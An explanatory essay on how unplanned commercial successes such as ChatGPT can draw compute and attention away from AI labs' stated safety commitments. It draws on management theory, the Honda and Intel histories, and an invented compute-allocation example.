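# How an unplanned product success can reorient an AI lab's safety priorities

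## What AI labs promise about safety, and how stated and actual strategy differ

Frontier AI labs are companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models and sell access to them. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. All three began mainly as research organisations and have published documents that name safety among their main aims. Safety here means preventing serious harm from AI systems, whether from misuse, model errors, or behaviour that developers cannot control. The labs have also become large businesses, in OpenAI's case because of ChatGPT, a chatbot it released in 2022 as a research preview.

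A lab can shift its spending away from its stated priorities without changing the statement. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI committed itself to doing "the research required to make AGI safe". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.) OpenAI attached no budget, team or share of equipment to that commitment, so it could double or halve its safety research without changing the charter's wording.

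In *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits*, a Financial Times report that The Irish Times ran in February 2026, ten current and former OpenAI employees said the company had moved resources from experimental work to the language models behind ChatGPT. Researchers apply to top executives for computing "credits", and several people close to the company said that applicants who worked on anything other than large language models often got nothing, or too little to test their ideas. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, rejected this description and said that long-term, foundational research still takes most of the company's computing power and investment. Both accounts may be right, because if most foundational research now concerns language models, it can keep most of the resources while other research shrinks. The employees were talking mainly about exploratory research, which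 overlaps only partly with safety.

### How a lab uses its computing power

The resource in dispute is compute, meaning processing capacity, mostly specialised chips in data centres. A lab needs it to train models, serve users and do research. To train a new model, engineers run huge amounts of text and other data through it and adjust billions of internal numbers until its predictions improve, which can occupy thousands of chips for weeks or months. To serve users, which engineers call inference, the lab runs the finished model again for every request, so it needs more chips as it gains customers and their tasks get longer. Research uses the rest, including experiments with new training methods and most technical safety work, such as checking whether a model will help someone build a weapon, examining its internal workings, or trying out ways for people to supervise it.

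Labs cannot fix a compute shortage quickly, because they have to arrange chips, electricity and buildings years ahead. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) takes its figures from the prospectus Anthropic published before selling shares to the public. Compute is the company's largest operating expense. It cost $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, against revenue of $11.6 billion, and Anthropic has committed to spending at least $542 billion on compute and infrastructure in the future. Its main suppliers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, also compete with it and may put their own needs first. OpenAI has described the same pressure to its investors. *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, by the newsletter writer taekim, quotes a company memo as saying "compute is now a product constraint".

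Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion in 2025, including $4.1 billion on compute for research and training and $2.7 billion on compute for serving users. Epoch AI based these figures on press reports and calls them somewhat speculative. By its estimates, serving users took about 28% of Anthropic's expenses, compared with 12% at MiniMax and 3% at Z.ai, two Chinese developers with a tiny fraction of Anthropic's revenue. This is consistent with customers using more of a lab's chips as their number grows, but data from three companies over three different periods can't establish a trend. Epoch AI has no separate category for safety research, so its estimates don't show how much Anthropic spent on it.

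Labs cannot always move compute freely among the three uses. Cloud companies also host the labs' models for their own customers, and a lab may lack the operational control to move that capacity to research, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Serving customers also brings in money for more chips. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic earned a little over two dollars for every dollar it spent on compute. A popular product can therefore shrink the share of compute that goes to safety research while the absolute amount grows, and which figure matters depends on what the lab promised.

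### Four kinds of safety commitment

A safety commitment is a promise to spend on safety, to test before release, or to stop or delay under specified conditions. Labs sometimes also commit to giving particular people the power to enforce these promises.

AI labs sometimes promise to reserve money, staff or compute for safety research. In July 2023 OpenAI said that over the next four years it would devote 20% of the compute it had secured so far to learning how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Labs also make promises about testing. That same month, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, told the White House that they would put their systems through internal and external security testing before release.

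Stopping conditions are circumstances in which a lab says it will hold back. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, Anthropic committed to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. Governance powers determine who can overrule the managers. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a structure in which the Long-Term Benefit Trust generally elects and removes a majority of the board. The trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company.

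Each kind of promise leaves room for practice to differ from the wording. The 20% promise is the easiest to quantify, because OpenAI tied it to the compute it had secured by mid-2023. In the investor memo that taekim quoted, OpenAI put its capacity at 0.2 gigawatts in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and 1.9 in 2025 (the industry measures data centres by the electricity they draw). A fifth of the 2023 figure is 0.04 gigawatts, or about 2% of the 2025 figure. OpenAI may have counted chips on order as "secured", which would make the percentage higher. Even so, a fast-growing lab can keep a promise of this form to the letter while the safety team's share of its compute falls sharply.

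A lab that promises only to test its models can keep that promise with two days of tests or two months, and the tests can be shallow or thorough. A promise to stop under certain conditions can leave open who decides whether those conditions have been met. Governance powers are the hardest to judge from outside, because a trust that never intervenes may have had no reason to, or may have been unable to. The AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic's founders and employees can together overrule the company's trust.

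### Stated, realised and emergent strategy

Management scholars studied the gap between plans and conduct in ordinary companies long before AI labs existed. In *Of strategies, deliberate and emergent*, Mintzberg and Waters (1985) treated strategy as a pattern in what an organisation does over time, which let them compare that pattern with what its leaders had intended. A strategy is deliberate when the organisation follows the course its leaders intended. It is emergent when the organisation acts consistently in a way its leaders did not intend, or despite their intentions. Intentions that are never carried out are unrealised strategy.

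An AI lab's realised strategy is what it actually funds, builds and releases, including both the deliberate and the emergent parts. Its stated strategy is the set of priorities it announces in charters, plans and policies. These may differ from what its leaders intend, since leaders may announce something more agreeable than what they mean to do. If a lab's spending departs from its charter, an unplanned success may have diverted the lab from its original intentions, or its leaders may never have meant the charter to govern spending. An outsider who sees only the charter and the spending cannot tell which explanation is correct.

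Pure cases are rare. For a perfectly deliberate strategy, leaders would need precise intentions, everyone in the organisation would have to share them, and no outside force could interfere. A perfectly emergent strategy would need consistent action with no intention behind it at all. Mintzberg and Waters placed real strategies on a continuum between these extremes and described eight types:

- planned, where leaders set out detailed intentions and enforce them through budgets and controls;
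- entrepreneurial, where the organisation follows one leader's personal vision;
- ideological, where members act on beliefs they share;
- umbrella, where leaders set boundaries and leave the rest to their staff;
- process, where leaders control hiring and structure but leave the content of strategy to others;
- unconnected, where one unit goes its own way;
- consensus, where people converge by adjusting to one another;
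- imposed, where an outside force, such as a dominant customer, dictates the course.

A lab that has a safety charter and gives its research teams a good deal of freedom has something close to an umbrella strategy. Its staff can start a product well within the charter's limits, and the product can grow until it uses most of the lab's chips without anyone violating the charter.

Whether a strategy is emergent or deliberate also depends on whose intentions count. The engineers who build a product intend every step of it, so a strategy that is emergent from the chief executive's point of view may be deliberate from theirs. *Decision-Making by Precedent and the Founding of American Honda* (Casadesus-Masanell and Heilbron, 2016) makes this point about Honda, the case that scholars of emergent strategy cite most often.

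### Honda in the United States

In 1975 the Boston Consulting Group told the British government that Japanese motorcycle makers had beaten British ones through huge production volumes, which kept their costs low. Richard Pascale, a management scholar, doubted that Honda had followed such a tidy plan. He interviewed the managers who had opened Honda's American business and published their story in 1984.

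Kihachiro Kawashima, who ran Honda's American subsidiary from 1959, told Pascale that "we had no strategy" beyond seeing whether Honda could sell something in the United States. Takeo Fujisawa, the company's chief strategist in Japan, authorised $1 million for the venture without discussing profits or a deadline for breaking even. The team took four models in equal numbers and expected the larger ones to sell best. By spring 1960 customers were reporting leaking oil and failed clutches, because Americans rode the big machines harder than Honda's designers had allowed for. Kawashima had to recall the big machines, which left him with the Super Cub, a 50cc model that head office had not expected to sell well and that motorcycle dealers had mostly ignored.

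The team placed it in sporting goods, hardware and lawn-mower repair shops. Honda's American sales rose from 1,315 motorcycles in 1960 to 227,600 in 1965. Even the famous 1963 advertising slogan, "You meet the nicest people on a Honda", came from lower in the company, and the director of sales had to talk Kawashima and the treasurer out of a rival proposal.

Scholars dispute this account. Mair's *Learning from Japan?* (1999) cites a report that Fujisawa intended from the outset to use the Super Cub to compete in the American market. Casadesus-Masanell and Heilbron argue that Kawashima modelled important decisions on Fujisawa's earlier ones in Japan.

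One of those decisions is evidence about how far subordinates stray from their leaders' priorities when nobody instructs them. While the larger machines were failing, or shortly before, the department store Montgomery Ward offered to sell 650 Super Cubs a year. The subsidiary had sold only about 200 motorcycles in its first months, but Kawashima turned the offer down without consulting Fujisawa. An opportunist would have accepted, but Fujisawa had given up a profitable customer in Japan to avoid depending on a large buyer's plans, and Casadesus-Masanell and Heilbron infer that Kawashima followed his example. If they are right, staff can carry out their leaders' priorities without orders, provided they have seen the leaders give something up for those priorities.

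Honda's American sales collapsed in 1966, from an average of 20,000 motorcycles a month to 8,000, and at times to as few as 2,000. Fujisawa blamed complacency over a design that Honda had not updated. Mair notes that the business later recovered through sales of the larger motorcycles that Honda had originally expected to sell.

Mintzberg argued that a proper planning process would have eliminated Honda's Super Cub, and concluded that companies do well to let their people learn as they go. Other firms have changed course in a comparable way, including Intel when it left the memory-chip business. The lesson applies only partly to AI labs. Honda gave up a sales forecast, which it had made for its own use and was free to drop once customers proved it wrong. A lab makes a safety commitment to other people, and makes it for the occasions when a more attractive course turns up, so changing course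 then can defeat the commitment's purpose.

### Drift and open changes of policy

Drift is a gradual loosening of a commitment in practice, without an open decision to abandon it. The organisational scholar Scott Snook described a closely related process, "practical drift", in *Friendly Fire* (2000), a study of why American fighter jets shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994. Separate units had each adapted the written procedures to their daily work for sensible reasons, until the procedures no longer matched what people did.

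An AI lab could drift in the same way. Suppose it promises to test every model before release, then allows six weeks for one model, three for the next because a rival has just launched, and ten days for the one after that. A manager has a reason for each cut, and nobody proposes to give up testing. The lab still keeps its promise as written, but it now does far less testing than readers of the promise expected.

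In an open change of policy, by contrast, leaders announce the new rule, date it and give their reasons before staff begin to act on it. People who object then know what to object to and whom to address. Such a change can be justified if a test turns out to detect nothing useful or a risk proves smaller than the lab had feared. A lab that kept every early rule would waste effort it could spend on better protection. A lab can also be open about what it will not do. According to Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic will not slow the pace of AI development on its own and holds that most such measures have to apply across the industry. Some might think that position too weak, but a company that has explained it to investors is not drifting when it acts on it.

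Whether a lab has drifted from its stated strategy depends more on the order of events than on the quality of the new policy. If a lab relaxes its practice in the spring and rewrites its policy in the autumn, it drifted in the months between, even if the new policy is better. Outsiders have trouble establishing that order because labs publish their commitments but keep most of their internal budgets private. Much of the evidence comes from departing employees, leaked memos and the filings companies must make when they sell shares.

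## How everyday allocation decisions override a stated strategy

An organisation usually drifts from its priorities through small decisions about who gets money, people or equipment, which management scholars collectively call the resource allocation process. Managers at several levels make these decisions, often to solve an immediate problem, such as a factory that is short of space or a team that needs more chips. Few of them think they are making strategy, but their decisions add up to the organisation's realised strategy. By the time leaders debate a change of direction, their staff may already have made most of that change.

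### How a project wins resources

Joseph Bower of Harvard Business School published the best-known model of this process in 1970, after studying how a large company with many businesses chose its investments. According to Lesner's summary in *Inside Corporate Entrepreneurship* (2015), Bower found that projects start near the bottom of the company and that top managers influence them mostly from a distance. Most scholars in 1970 thought instead that top managers designed a strategy for others to carry out.

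The process begins when front-line staff define a project. They notice a need or an opportunity, forecast sales, choose the technology, work out the costs and draft a request for money. In Bower's account, this work happens at the bottom of the company because the people there have the necessary knowledge. Someone at headquarters can't easily tell whether a plant needs another production line. In an AI lab, three engineers might build a rough version of a new tool and estimate how many chips they would need to offer it to customers.

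The project then needs a middle manager's support, a stage Bower called impetus. The manager argues for the project, looks for allies and stakes their reputation, and sometimes their career, on its success. Top managers rarely know enough to judge the technical case, so they depend on the people who vouch for it. Robert Burgelman of Stanford, who later extended Bower's model, wrote that "most of the time, knowledge and facts tend to win over positional power".

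Middle managers consider how the company will judge them when they choose which projects to support. Top managers influence these choices through reporting lines, budget rules, performance measures and rewards, which Bower called the structural context. Burgelman later added culture, including the norms that new staff absorb. A manager paid according to quarterly sales will look for projects that raise them, even if the official plan gives priority to something else.

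Top managers therefore see only the proposals that managers below them chose to put forward, with figures prepared by each project's supporters. Even if they judge these proposals fairly, they may never learn which projects were held back. If a lab judges its managers by user growth and model performance, those managers have little reason to take a risk on a safety project whose best outcome is that nothing goes wrong. Fewer safety proposals will then reach the top, even if everyone at the lab thinks safety is important.

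### Initiatives outside the strategy

Bower's model covered investments in businesses that a company already understood. Burgelman found a different kind of project in the late 1970s when he studied a division that a large diversified company had set up to develop new businesses. *My Own Book Review* (Burgelman, 2015) describes how he reconstructed the history of several ventures, some successful and some failing, and then followed them for almost a year. Bower's model did not account for much of what the ventures' managers did. They were working on businesses outside the company's strategy, and part of their job was to get the strategy changed.

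Burgelman responded by distinguishing two kinds of project. Induced initiatives follow the existing strategy, while autonomous initiatives start at lower levels of the organization and fall outside it. The difference has little to do with size. At the chip maker Intel, a new microprocessor is an induced initiative even though it takes billions of dollars in manufacturing investment, because Intel knows how to make microprocessors. An autonomous initiative usually starts small, but it involves the company "doing what it is not sure it can do well", in Burgelman's words.

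An autonomous initiative can't win resources in the normal way, because the measures used to judge projects are designed for the existing strategy. Its supporters have to find unclaimed money or equipment and use it to produce an early success, then try to persuade top managers to adopt the initiative as official strategy. Burgelman called this process strategic context determination. If it works, top managers rewrite the strategy to include something the company is already doing, which Burgelman called retroactive rationalising. In *A Model of the Interaction of Strategic Behavior, Corporate Context*, Burgelman (1983) argued more generally that the current strategy prompts some of what staff do, but changes in strategy follow autonomous behaviour.

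Persuading top managers is a political process with few rules. When an initiative is young, nobody knows whether it belongs in the company's future, and many initiatives disappear before anyone finds out. Top managers also tend to refine their budget rules and measures over time. These changes prevent some failures, but they also leave less room for projects that could change the company's direction.

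In these terms, safety research at a lab with a safety charter is an induced initiative, while a product that nobody planned is an autonomous one. Safety research will therefore have the easier path if the lab's budget rules and measures reflect its charter. But a company can allocate resources by a financial measure unconnected to its official strategy. *Revisiting the Theory of Intra-Organizational Ecology and Organizational Change*, which turns Burgelman's theory into a computer simulation, treats such measures as a way for a company to adapt, because they transmit market pressure even while its leaders hold on to an old plan. The standard example is Intel, where a financial rule shifted factory production away from the product that had built the company's reputation.

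### Intel and the memory business

Gordon Moore and Robert Noyce founded Intel in 1968, and it became the first company to succeed with DRAM (dynamic random-access memory), a type of chip that holds the data a computer is working on. Memory was central to the company's strategy and identity. Andrew Grove, who ran Intel with Moore, recalled in a passage quoted on the business website Commoncog that ten years into the business "Intel still stood for memories".

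By then Japanese companies were making memory chips more cheaply. *Confronting the Japanese Challenge* (Lécuyer, 2019), a history of Intel's manufacturing, reports that in the 1970s typically only 10 to 20% of the chips Intel made worked. Intel had raised the figure to about 50% by mid-1984, but engineers who visited Japanese plants from autumn 1983 found figures of around 90%. Intel also left its equipment idle about four-fifths of the time. It had prospered anyway by being first to sell complicated new chips and charging high prices for them. It lost that advantage once several companies could make the same memory chip.

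Meanwhile Intel had developed the microprocessor, a chip that contains a computer's central processing unit. Lesner describes it as an unplanned variation that later shaped the company's strategy. IBM chose an Intel microprocessor for its personal computer, which went on sale in 1981, and demand grew quickly.

Intel made memory chips and microprocessors in the same factories, and its planners' rule for dividing the space was to maximise the margin per wafer start. This margin was the profit Intel expected from all the working chips on each new wafer entering production. The rule favoured microprocessors that sold at high prices over memory chips that sold at a loss. As Japanese competition pushed memory prices down, the planners gave memory fewer wafers, without anyone having to argue that Intel should leave the memory business.

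By 1984, according to Lécuyer, DRAMs brought in only 5% of Intel's sales, and Intel consistently sold them at a loss. In a *Harvard Business Review* article summarised by the consultancy Innosight, Bower and his colleague Clark Gilbert put memory at 4% of sales but found that it still took a third of Intel's research spending. The margin rule governed factory space but not the research budget, which still followed the official strategy, so Intel kept developing new generations of DRAMs even though it had almost stopped making them.

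In November 1984 Moore and Grove decided not to put a new one-megabit DRAM into production, although Intel's engineers had already designed it. Between then and October 1985, when Intel announced that it would leave the DRAM business, Grove asked Moore what a new chief executive would do if the board threw them both out. Moore answered at once that the new chief would get Intel out of memory. Rickard, in *Only the Paranoid Survive*, quotes the exchange from Grove's book of the same name, and Computable, a Dutch computing magazine, dates it to the summer of 1985.

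The conversation therefore took place well after the factories had moved and more than six months after the decision on the one-megabit chip. In both accounts Intel changed its factories first and its public strategy last, but the accounts differ on when research spending on memory stopped. Bower and Gilbert describe money as still being spent on it when Moore and Grove spoke, whereas Lécuyer says the two men ended all investment in DRAM technology in November 1984. Bower and Gilbert's figure of one-third may describe an earlier budget, or the spending may have taken longer to stop than the decision implied.

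### How much Moore and Grove decided

Burgelman studied Intel from the inside for twelve years and described the results in *Strategy Is Destiny*. He argued that middle managers effectively took the company out of DRAMs in 1983 and 1984 by giving factory space to microprocessors. Moore and Grove endorsed the choice afterwards. According to the industry website SemiWiki, Grove credited the middle managers who had allocated wafers from day to day.

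Lécuyer gives Moore and Grove a larger role. In autumn 1983 Intel had more orders than its factories could fill. Eugene Flath, who was in charge of making components, and Willard Kauffman, who ran the chip factories, decided to reserve Intel's capacity for its most advanced and profitable chips and have Japanese companies make its oldest products. Lécuyer writes that they did this "with Moore and Grove's support". Flath and Kauffman were also senior managers, who between them managed production for the whole company.

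If Lécuyer is right, Moore and Grove knew and approved of the principle their managers used to allocate capacity, which rules out the simplest bottom-up account, in which staff moved the company without its leaders noticing. But they could approve of giving space to the most profitable chips, a sensible response to a shortage, without seeing where this would lead or concluding that Intel should give up memory. If Bower and Gilbert's figure for research spending is even roughly right, Moore and Grove had not yet reached that conclusion, since they would hardly have spent so much on designing products they meant to drop.

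Lécuyer's evidence on this point is thin. He cites an interview that Flath gave in 2007, more than twenty years later, about a decision Flath had helped to make. Moore and Grove had demoted Flath in late 1984, and he may have remembered their support as firmer than it was. However, Grove's praise of middle managers doesn't rule out that he had approved the policy they were following. The two accounts probably disagree more about which part to call the decision than about what happened.

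Moore and Grove also did much more than approve the result. In 1983 and 1984 Intel's most profitable products were EPROMs, memory chips that keep their contents when the power is off. A planner who followed the margin rule would have wanted to make as many of them as possible. Starting in autumn 1984, Japanese companies cut EPROM prices by 90% in nine months. Intel lost $200 million in 1986. It recovered partly because Moore and Grove concentrated its engineers on microprocessors, refused to let other companies manufacture its new 386 chip, and reformed its factories. They could not have based these decisions on current margins. The margin rule had given planners a good reason to make fewer DRAMs, but they could not have used it to predict what would be profitable two years later.

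The same distinction applies to an AI lab. Its leaders may truthfully say that they never decided to reduce safety research, but they are still responsible for the reduction if they approved the compute allocation rule that caused it and could have foreseen that effect.

### An invented lab with 100 units of compute

A simple example makes the effect of such a rule easier to follow. The lab and all its figures are invented.

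The lab has 100 units of compute and a charter that puts safety first. Its managers rank the uses of compute by measured return and fill requests in that order until the units run out. Each unit used to serve customers brings in $3 million, and the managers expect each unit used for training to bring in $2 million. Nobody has found a way to measure the return on safety research, so it comes last. Customers need 70 units and the training team asks for 20, which leaves the 10 that the safety team wanted, so everyone is content.

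Then one product becomes very popular, and customers need 130 units. The charter has not changed, and the managers apply the same rule as before. They give all 100 units to serving customers, still have to turn some away, and have nothing left for safety research.

Demand did not have to grow anything like that much. Under this rule, safety research gets whatever remains after customers and the training team have taken what they need:

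safety compute = 100 − serving demand − 20, or zero if the result is negative.

As customer demand rises from 70 units of compute to 80, an increase of only a seventh, every extra unit comes out of the safety team's 10. The safety team then has none left, while the training team still has everything it asked for and no other team has lost any.

A protected budget changes this. Suppose the lab's leaders reserve 10 of the 100 units for safety research, whatever the demand from other teams. The managers then allocate only the remaining 90.

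| Units customers need | No protection: serving / training / safety | 10 units protected: serving / training / safety |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 70 / 20 / 10 | 70 / 20 / 10 |
| 75 | 75 / 20 / 5 | 75 / 15 / 10 |
| 80 | 80 / 20 / 0 | 80 / 10 / 10 |
| 100 | 100 / 0 / 0 | 90 / 0 / 10 |
| 130 | 100 / 0 / 0 | 90 / 0 / 10 |

Suppose a lab has 100 units of capacity and reserves 10 for its safety team. When customers need 70 units, the leaders can keep that promise without losing revenue. When customers need 130, the lab has to turn away 40 units of demand instead of 30, and at $3 million a unit, the reservation loses it $30 million in revenue. The leaders then find out whether they meant the promise, as colleagues start to ask whether the safety team could lend its units for just a few weeks.

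The training team also ends up with nothing when demand is high enough, but probably not for long. A lab that stops training new models soon has an outdated product, so the head of training would go to the chief executive and get an exception. If the leaders guaranteed training its 20 units, the lab would use the other 80 to serve customers, and the safety team would still have none. Exceptions tend to go to teams whose work, if stopped, would soon and visibly hurt the business.

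Buying more chips may not help either. If the lab expands from 100 units of compute to 150 while customer demand stays at 130, customers use 130, training uses the other 20, and safety research still gets nothing. The lab would need 160 units to supply all three, and demand may have grown again by the time it has them.

The leaders could instead assign safety research a dollar value. If they decided that each unit was worth $4 million in avoided harm, safety research would go to the top of the list and get its 10 units without special protection. But the figure would be a guess about events that may never happen, and managers who were turning away customers would have good reason to dispute it. A protected budget avoids that argument, at least until the leaders review the budget.

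Leaders also have to choose between protecting a fixed amount of compute and protecting a share. If the lab grows from 100 units to 200, a fixed safety budget of 10 falls from a tenth of its compute to a twentieth. OpenAI's 20% pledge has this weakness. A budget set at one-tenth would grow to 20 units, though the safety team might not be able to use them all well, since it would also need people to run the experiments.

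Intel's spending on memory research shows the drawback of protecting a budget. The margin rule did not cover that money, so it was in effect protected, although nobody seems to have intended this. It funded research for a business that Intel was leaving. A lab that protects safety research can likewise end up funding methods that no longer work on its newest models. It can address this by reviewing how the safety team uses its compute separately from how much the team gets. If the lab reviews both at once in a month when it is short of chips, the shortage is likely to decide the outcome.

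More generally, Bower and Gilbert advised top managers to pay less attention to the formal strategy and more to how their companies allocate resources, and to set up a way to bypass the normal process when necessary. Maritan and Helfat (2023), in *Resource Allocation Capability and Routines in Multi-Business Firms*, find that companies can use routines to allocate resources well, and argue against the common view that companies often misallocate them. A protected budget is itself a routine. The invented lab got into trouble because its routine left out something its leaders had said they valued.

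### How well the theory fits AI labs

Bower and Burgelman studied companies whose businesses competed to make money, but safety research is not a product line. Intel could infer from the low margin on its memory chips that other companies could make them more cheaply, which was a good reason to leave the business. A low measured return on safety research, however, may only mean that the lab can't measure the benefit, or that the benefit would go to people who are not its customers. A lab that underfunds its safety research therefore can't conclude, as Intel could about memory, that the work was not worth doing.

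Some safety work earns money. Business customers want a model that won't leak their data or obey instructions that an attacker has hidden in a document, and a lab can charge for preventing such failures. A lab that ranked its projects by return would probably fund this work well, but it would have more trouble justifying research on controlling systems that don't exist yet. Its total spending on safety could rise while its researchers moved towards problems that customers already notice, and an outsider who looked only at the total would miss the change.

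Research on other industries gives some reason to expect everyday allocation decisions to override a stated strategy. Clayton Christensen and Joseph Bower found that established companies often lost their lead to new technologies they understood well. Their main customers did not want the new technology, so middle managers chose projects with safer returns, and the new work was chronically short of money. An AI lab's customers can ask for faster replies or a lower price, but few will ask for a study of how to supervise a model that is still three years away.

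The theory's account of top managers fits AI labs less well. Bower assumed that top managers depend on subordinates for knowledge, which is true when a company makes hundreds of unrelated products. Cambridge Judge Business School describes a study of 340 diversified American companies, which found that headquarters may know too little about their units when the businesses are numerous and dissimilar. A frontier AI lab sells a few products that depend on the same few models, so its leaders should be much better informed. Lesner argues that Bower and Burgelman underrated top managers even in ordinary companies, since executives have outside contacts that their subordinates lack and often start changes themselves.

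Executives at AI labs may also allocate compute personally, as at OpenAI, where researchers apply to them for computing credits. If a vice-president reads each application, there are hardly any middle managers who could drop a safety project without executives noticing. This makes it harder to argue that a lab changed its priorities without anybody deciding to.

Such a lab might still behave much as Bower described. Executives who decide on requests one at a time can have a good reason for each decision and never consider the combined effect. They are also under pressure themselves, because investors ask about revenue and growth and customers complain when a service is slow. Later versions of Bower's model include these pressures, which shape the budget rules and rewards inside the company. Even without a written rule, a chief executive in this position may rank requests by commercial return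 as strictly as Intel's planners did.

How fast a lab can move its resources also matters. Burgelman thought Intel might have been lucky, in part because it could at first convert its factories from memory to other chips fairly easily. Except for capacity tied up in cloud contracts, a lab can often use the same chips to serve customers one week and run experiments the next. Its spending may therefore shift even faster than Intel's did, leaving its leaders less time to notice.

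This argument is based on a small number of companies. Burgelman built much of his theory on Intel, which survived, and *Revisiting the Theory of Intra-Organizational Ecology and Organizational Change* points out that a more general theory would need equally careful studies of other firms. Intel later became heavily dependent on the personal computer, which is a reason not to treat its methods as a formula.

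Leaders need someone to tell them when practice has moved away from the plan. Grove and Burgelman argued that a technology company's survival depends on its leaders recognising such a change, and they advised top managers to encourage debate and listen to dissenting views (reported in Stanford Graduate School of Business, 1996). In *Strategy-Making and Organizational Evolution*, Burgelman, Snihur and Thomas (2023) make the chief executive responsible for maintaining and updating the conditions under which projects compete inside a company. In an AI lab, that would include deciding whether safety research has to compete with serving customers at all.

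To find out which explanation applies to a particular lab, an investigator would want monthly records of how much compute went to each use and the documents executives had when they approved each request. If the executives saw the safety team's total falling every month and didn't stop it, they changed the lab's priorities knowingly. If they saw only separate requests, the change may have surprised them, though they could have asked for the total at any time.

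## How ChatGPT and Claude Code became central without having been planned

ChatGPT and Claude Code each became central to their company's business, though neither company had planned it. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 as a research preview and expected modest interest. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, began in 2024 as one engineer's side project.

### How OpenAI came to release a chatbot

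According to *The inside story of ChatGPT* (Kahn, 2023), ChatGPT began as a way to improve OpenAI's language models. Researchers wanted to train a model by trial and error, rewarding it for good answers, and conversations would give them constant feedback. In early 2022 they started building a chat interface for GPT-3.5, which OpenAI also offered to software developers.

Early tests did not suggest that ChatGPT would be a hit. The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024) reports that the team gave a prototype to about 50 friends and relatives. Liam Fedus, one of the researchers, recalled that about a tenth of them used it every day. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told Kahn that testers weren't sure what to talk to it about. OpenAI set the chatbot aside and tried to build others for particular professions, but it lacked the right data to train them. These also failed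 to catch on inside the company, according to a Forbes article quoted by the software developer Willison (2025). Brockman told Forbes that "none of us were that enamored" of the general chatbot either.

OpenAI went back to the chatbot in November. Some staff wanted to wait for GPT-4, a more capable model already in development, but John Schulman, a cofounder, decided to release the chatbot at the end of the month. Fedus and his colleague Christina Kim told The Verge that Schulman and Sam Altman, the chief executive, thought it important to get AI into people's hands quickly. Altman also hoped to beat a competitor to market, according to an Atlantic article excerpted in Briefly's *The World Still Hasn't Made Sense of ChatGPT*. OpenAI was also raising money at the time, though it told Kahn the timing was a coincidence.

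The team had two weeks to prepare and spent much of that time on red teaming, or attacking a system to find its weaknesses. They judged ChatGPT by whether it was worse than models already in use. In *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (Heaven, 2023), Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, said the team did not see ChatGPT as a completely new risk, because GPT-3.5 was already public and they considered it safe enough. Schulman said limited evaluations had shown ChatGPT to be somewhat more factual and safer than other models.

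That was a reasonable standard for a small preview, but it didn't account for the number of users. Suppose a chatbot gives a seriously harmful answer once in every 100,000 conversations. That is one such answer every two days if 50,000 people each have one conversation a day, and 300 a day if 30 million people do. The risk per conversation is the same, but the company now needs people to find those answers and ways to prevent them, both of which it could do without when it had fewer users.

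OpenAI's staff did not expect anything like 30 million users. Some of them bet on how many people would try ChatGPT in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000, according to a 2023 Atlantic report quoted by Willison (2023). The Verge describes an internal poll in which most guesses fell between 10,000 and 50,000. One person suggested a million, which colleagues called wildly optimistic. These may have been separate polls, or employees may have remembered the same one differently. Business Insider's *OpenAI's president had no idea ChatGPT would be such a hit* (2023) reports that Brockman expected no more than "one tweet thread with 5k likes".

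The Atlantic also reported that many employees who were not directly involved, including some in safety functions, did not realise that ChatGPT had launched. But Jan Leike, who led the team working on making models do what users want, told Heaven that everybody at OpenAI had sat down and tried to break the model. He may have been speaking loosely, or people may have tested the chatbot without hearing when it would go public. If The Atlantic's sources are right, OpenAI did not ask all its safety staff about the release. That would have been unremarkable, because the company regarded ChatGPT as a more convenient version of an existing model.

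### From research preview to official strategy

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Within hours, users in Japan overloaded its servers while the researchers in San Francisco slept. Brockman announced that it had reached a million users in five days. Kim told The Verge that the team's monitoring dashboards "were just always red". Many visitors saw only a message that ChatGPT was at capacity. Two months after launch, it had more than 30 million users.

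ChatGPT's users all used it for free. Altman said each interaction cost OpenAI a few cents in computing. If 30 million people had one three-cent interaction a week, OpenAI would spend about $47 million a year. It had projected just under $30 million in revenue for the whole of 2022, according to documents Kahn saw. OpenAI therefore had to find money and chips for ChatGPT, restrict access to it, or shut it down.

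OpenAI chose to expand. In mid-January 2023 it opened a waiting list for businesses that wanted to pay to build ChatGPT into their own products. Later that month Microsoft announced a further investment of up to $10 billion, and in February OpenAI introduced a $20 monthly subscription. By early March Agarwal had told Heaven that "ChatGPT is a product now".

No single announcement made ChatGPT part of OpenAI's official strategy, but the financial documents suggest that it was by January. OpenAI showed investors a forecast of $200 million in revenue for 2023 and more than $1 billion for 2024, and it counted on ChatGPT to attract the customers.

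The organisation changed more slowly. OpenAI had about 300 employees in January 2023 and roughly 2,000 by the end of 2024. The small group behind the launch grew into a large team with its own heads of product and engineering. The team's priorities for 2025 were accuracy, speed and presentation. Nick Turley, the head of product, told The Verge that the company had become "pretty sidetracked" by improving the chatbot, when it had meant to build something much more useful.

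Burgelman's account of how an autonomous initiative becomes official strategy fits much of this history. The chat interface began as an induced project, because OpenAI's strategy was to build better models and the researchers wanted conversations for training. It became autonomous when OpenAI offered it to the general public, a market the company had little experience with. ChatGPT's success was so visible that its supporters hardly needed to argue for it, and top managers settled its strategic context in two or three months. New teams, revenue forecasts and product goals then changed the structural context in which later projects competed.

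The model does not fit the decision to launch ChatGPT as well, because the product's champion was a cofounder, not a middle manager, and the chief executive agreed with him. They had shelved the project once and knew what they were reviving, so the release was deliberate, even though the chatbot's central place in the company was emergent.

OpenAI seems to have had at least part of its argument for releasing products before it had ChatGPT, rather than inventing all of it afterwards to fit ChatGPT's success. Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, told Kahn in January 2023 that nobody could build AGI by staying in the lab, because only real use shows what people will do with a system. Her examples came from GPT-3, which OpenAI had released in 2020. The company had feared that people would use it for political disinformation, but found that the most common abuse was advertising spam.

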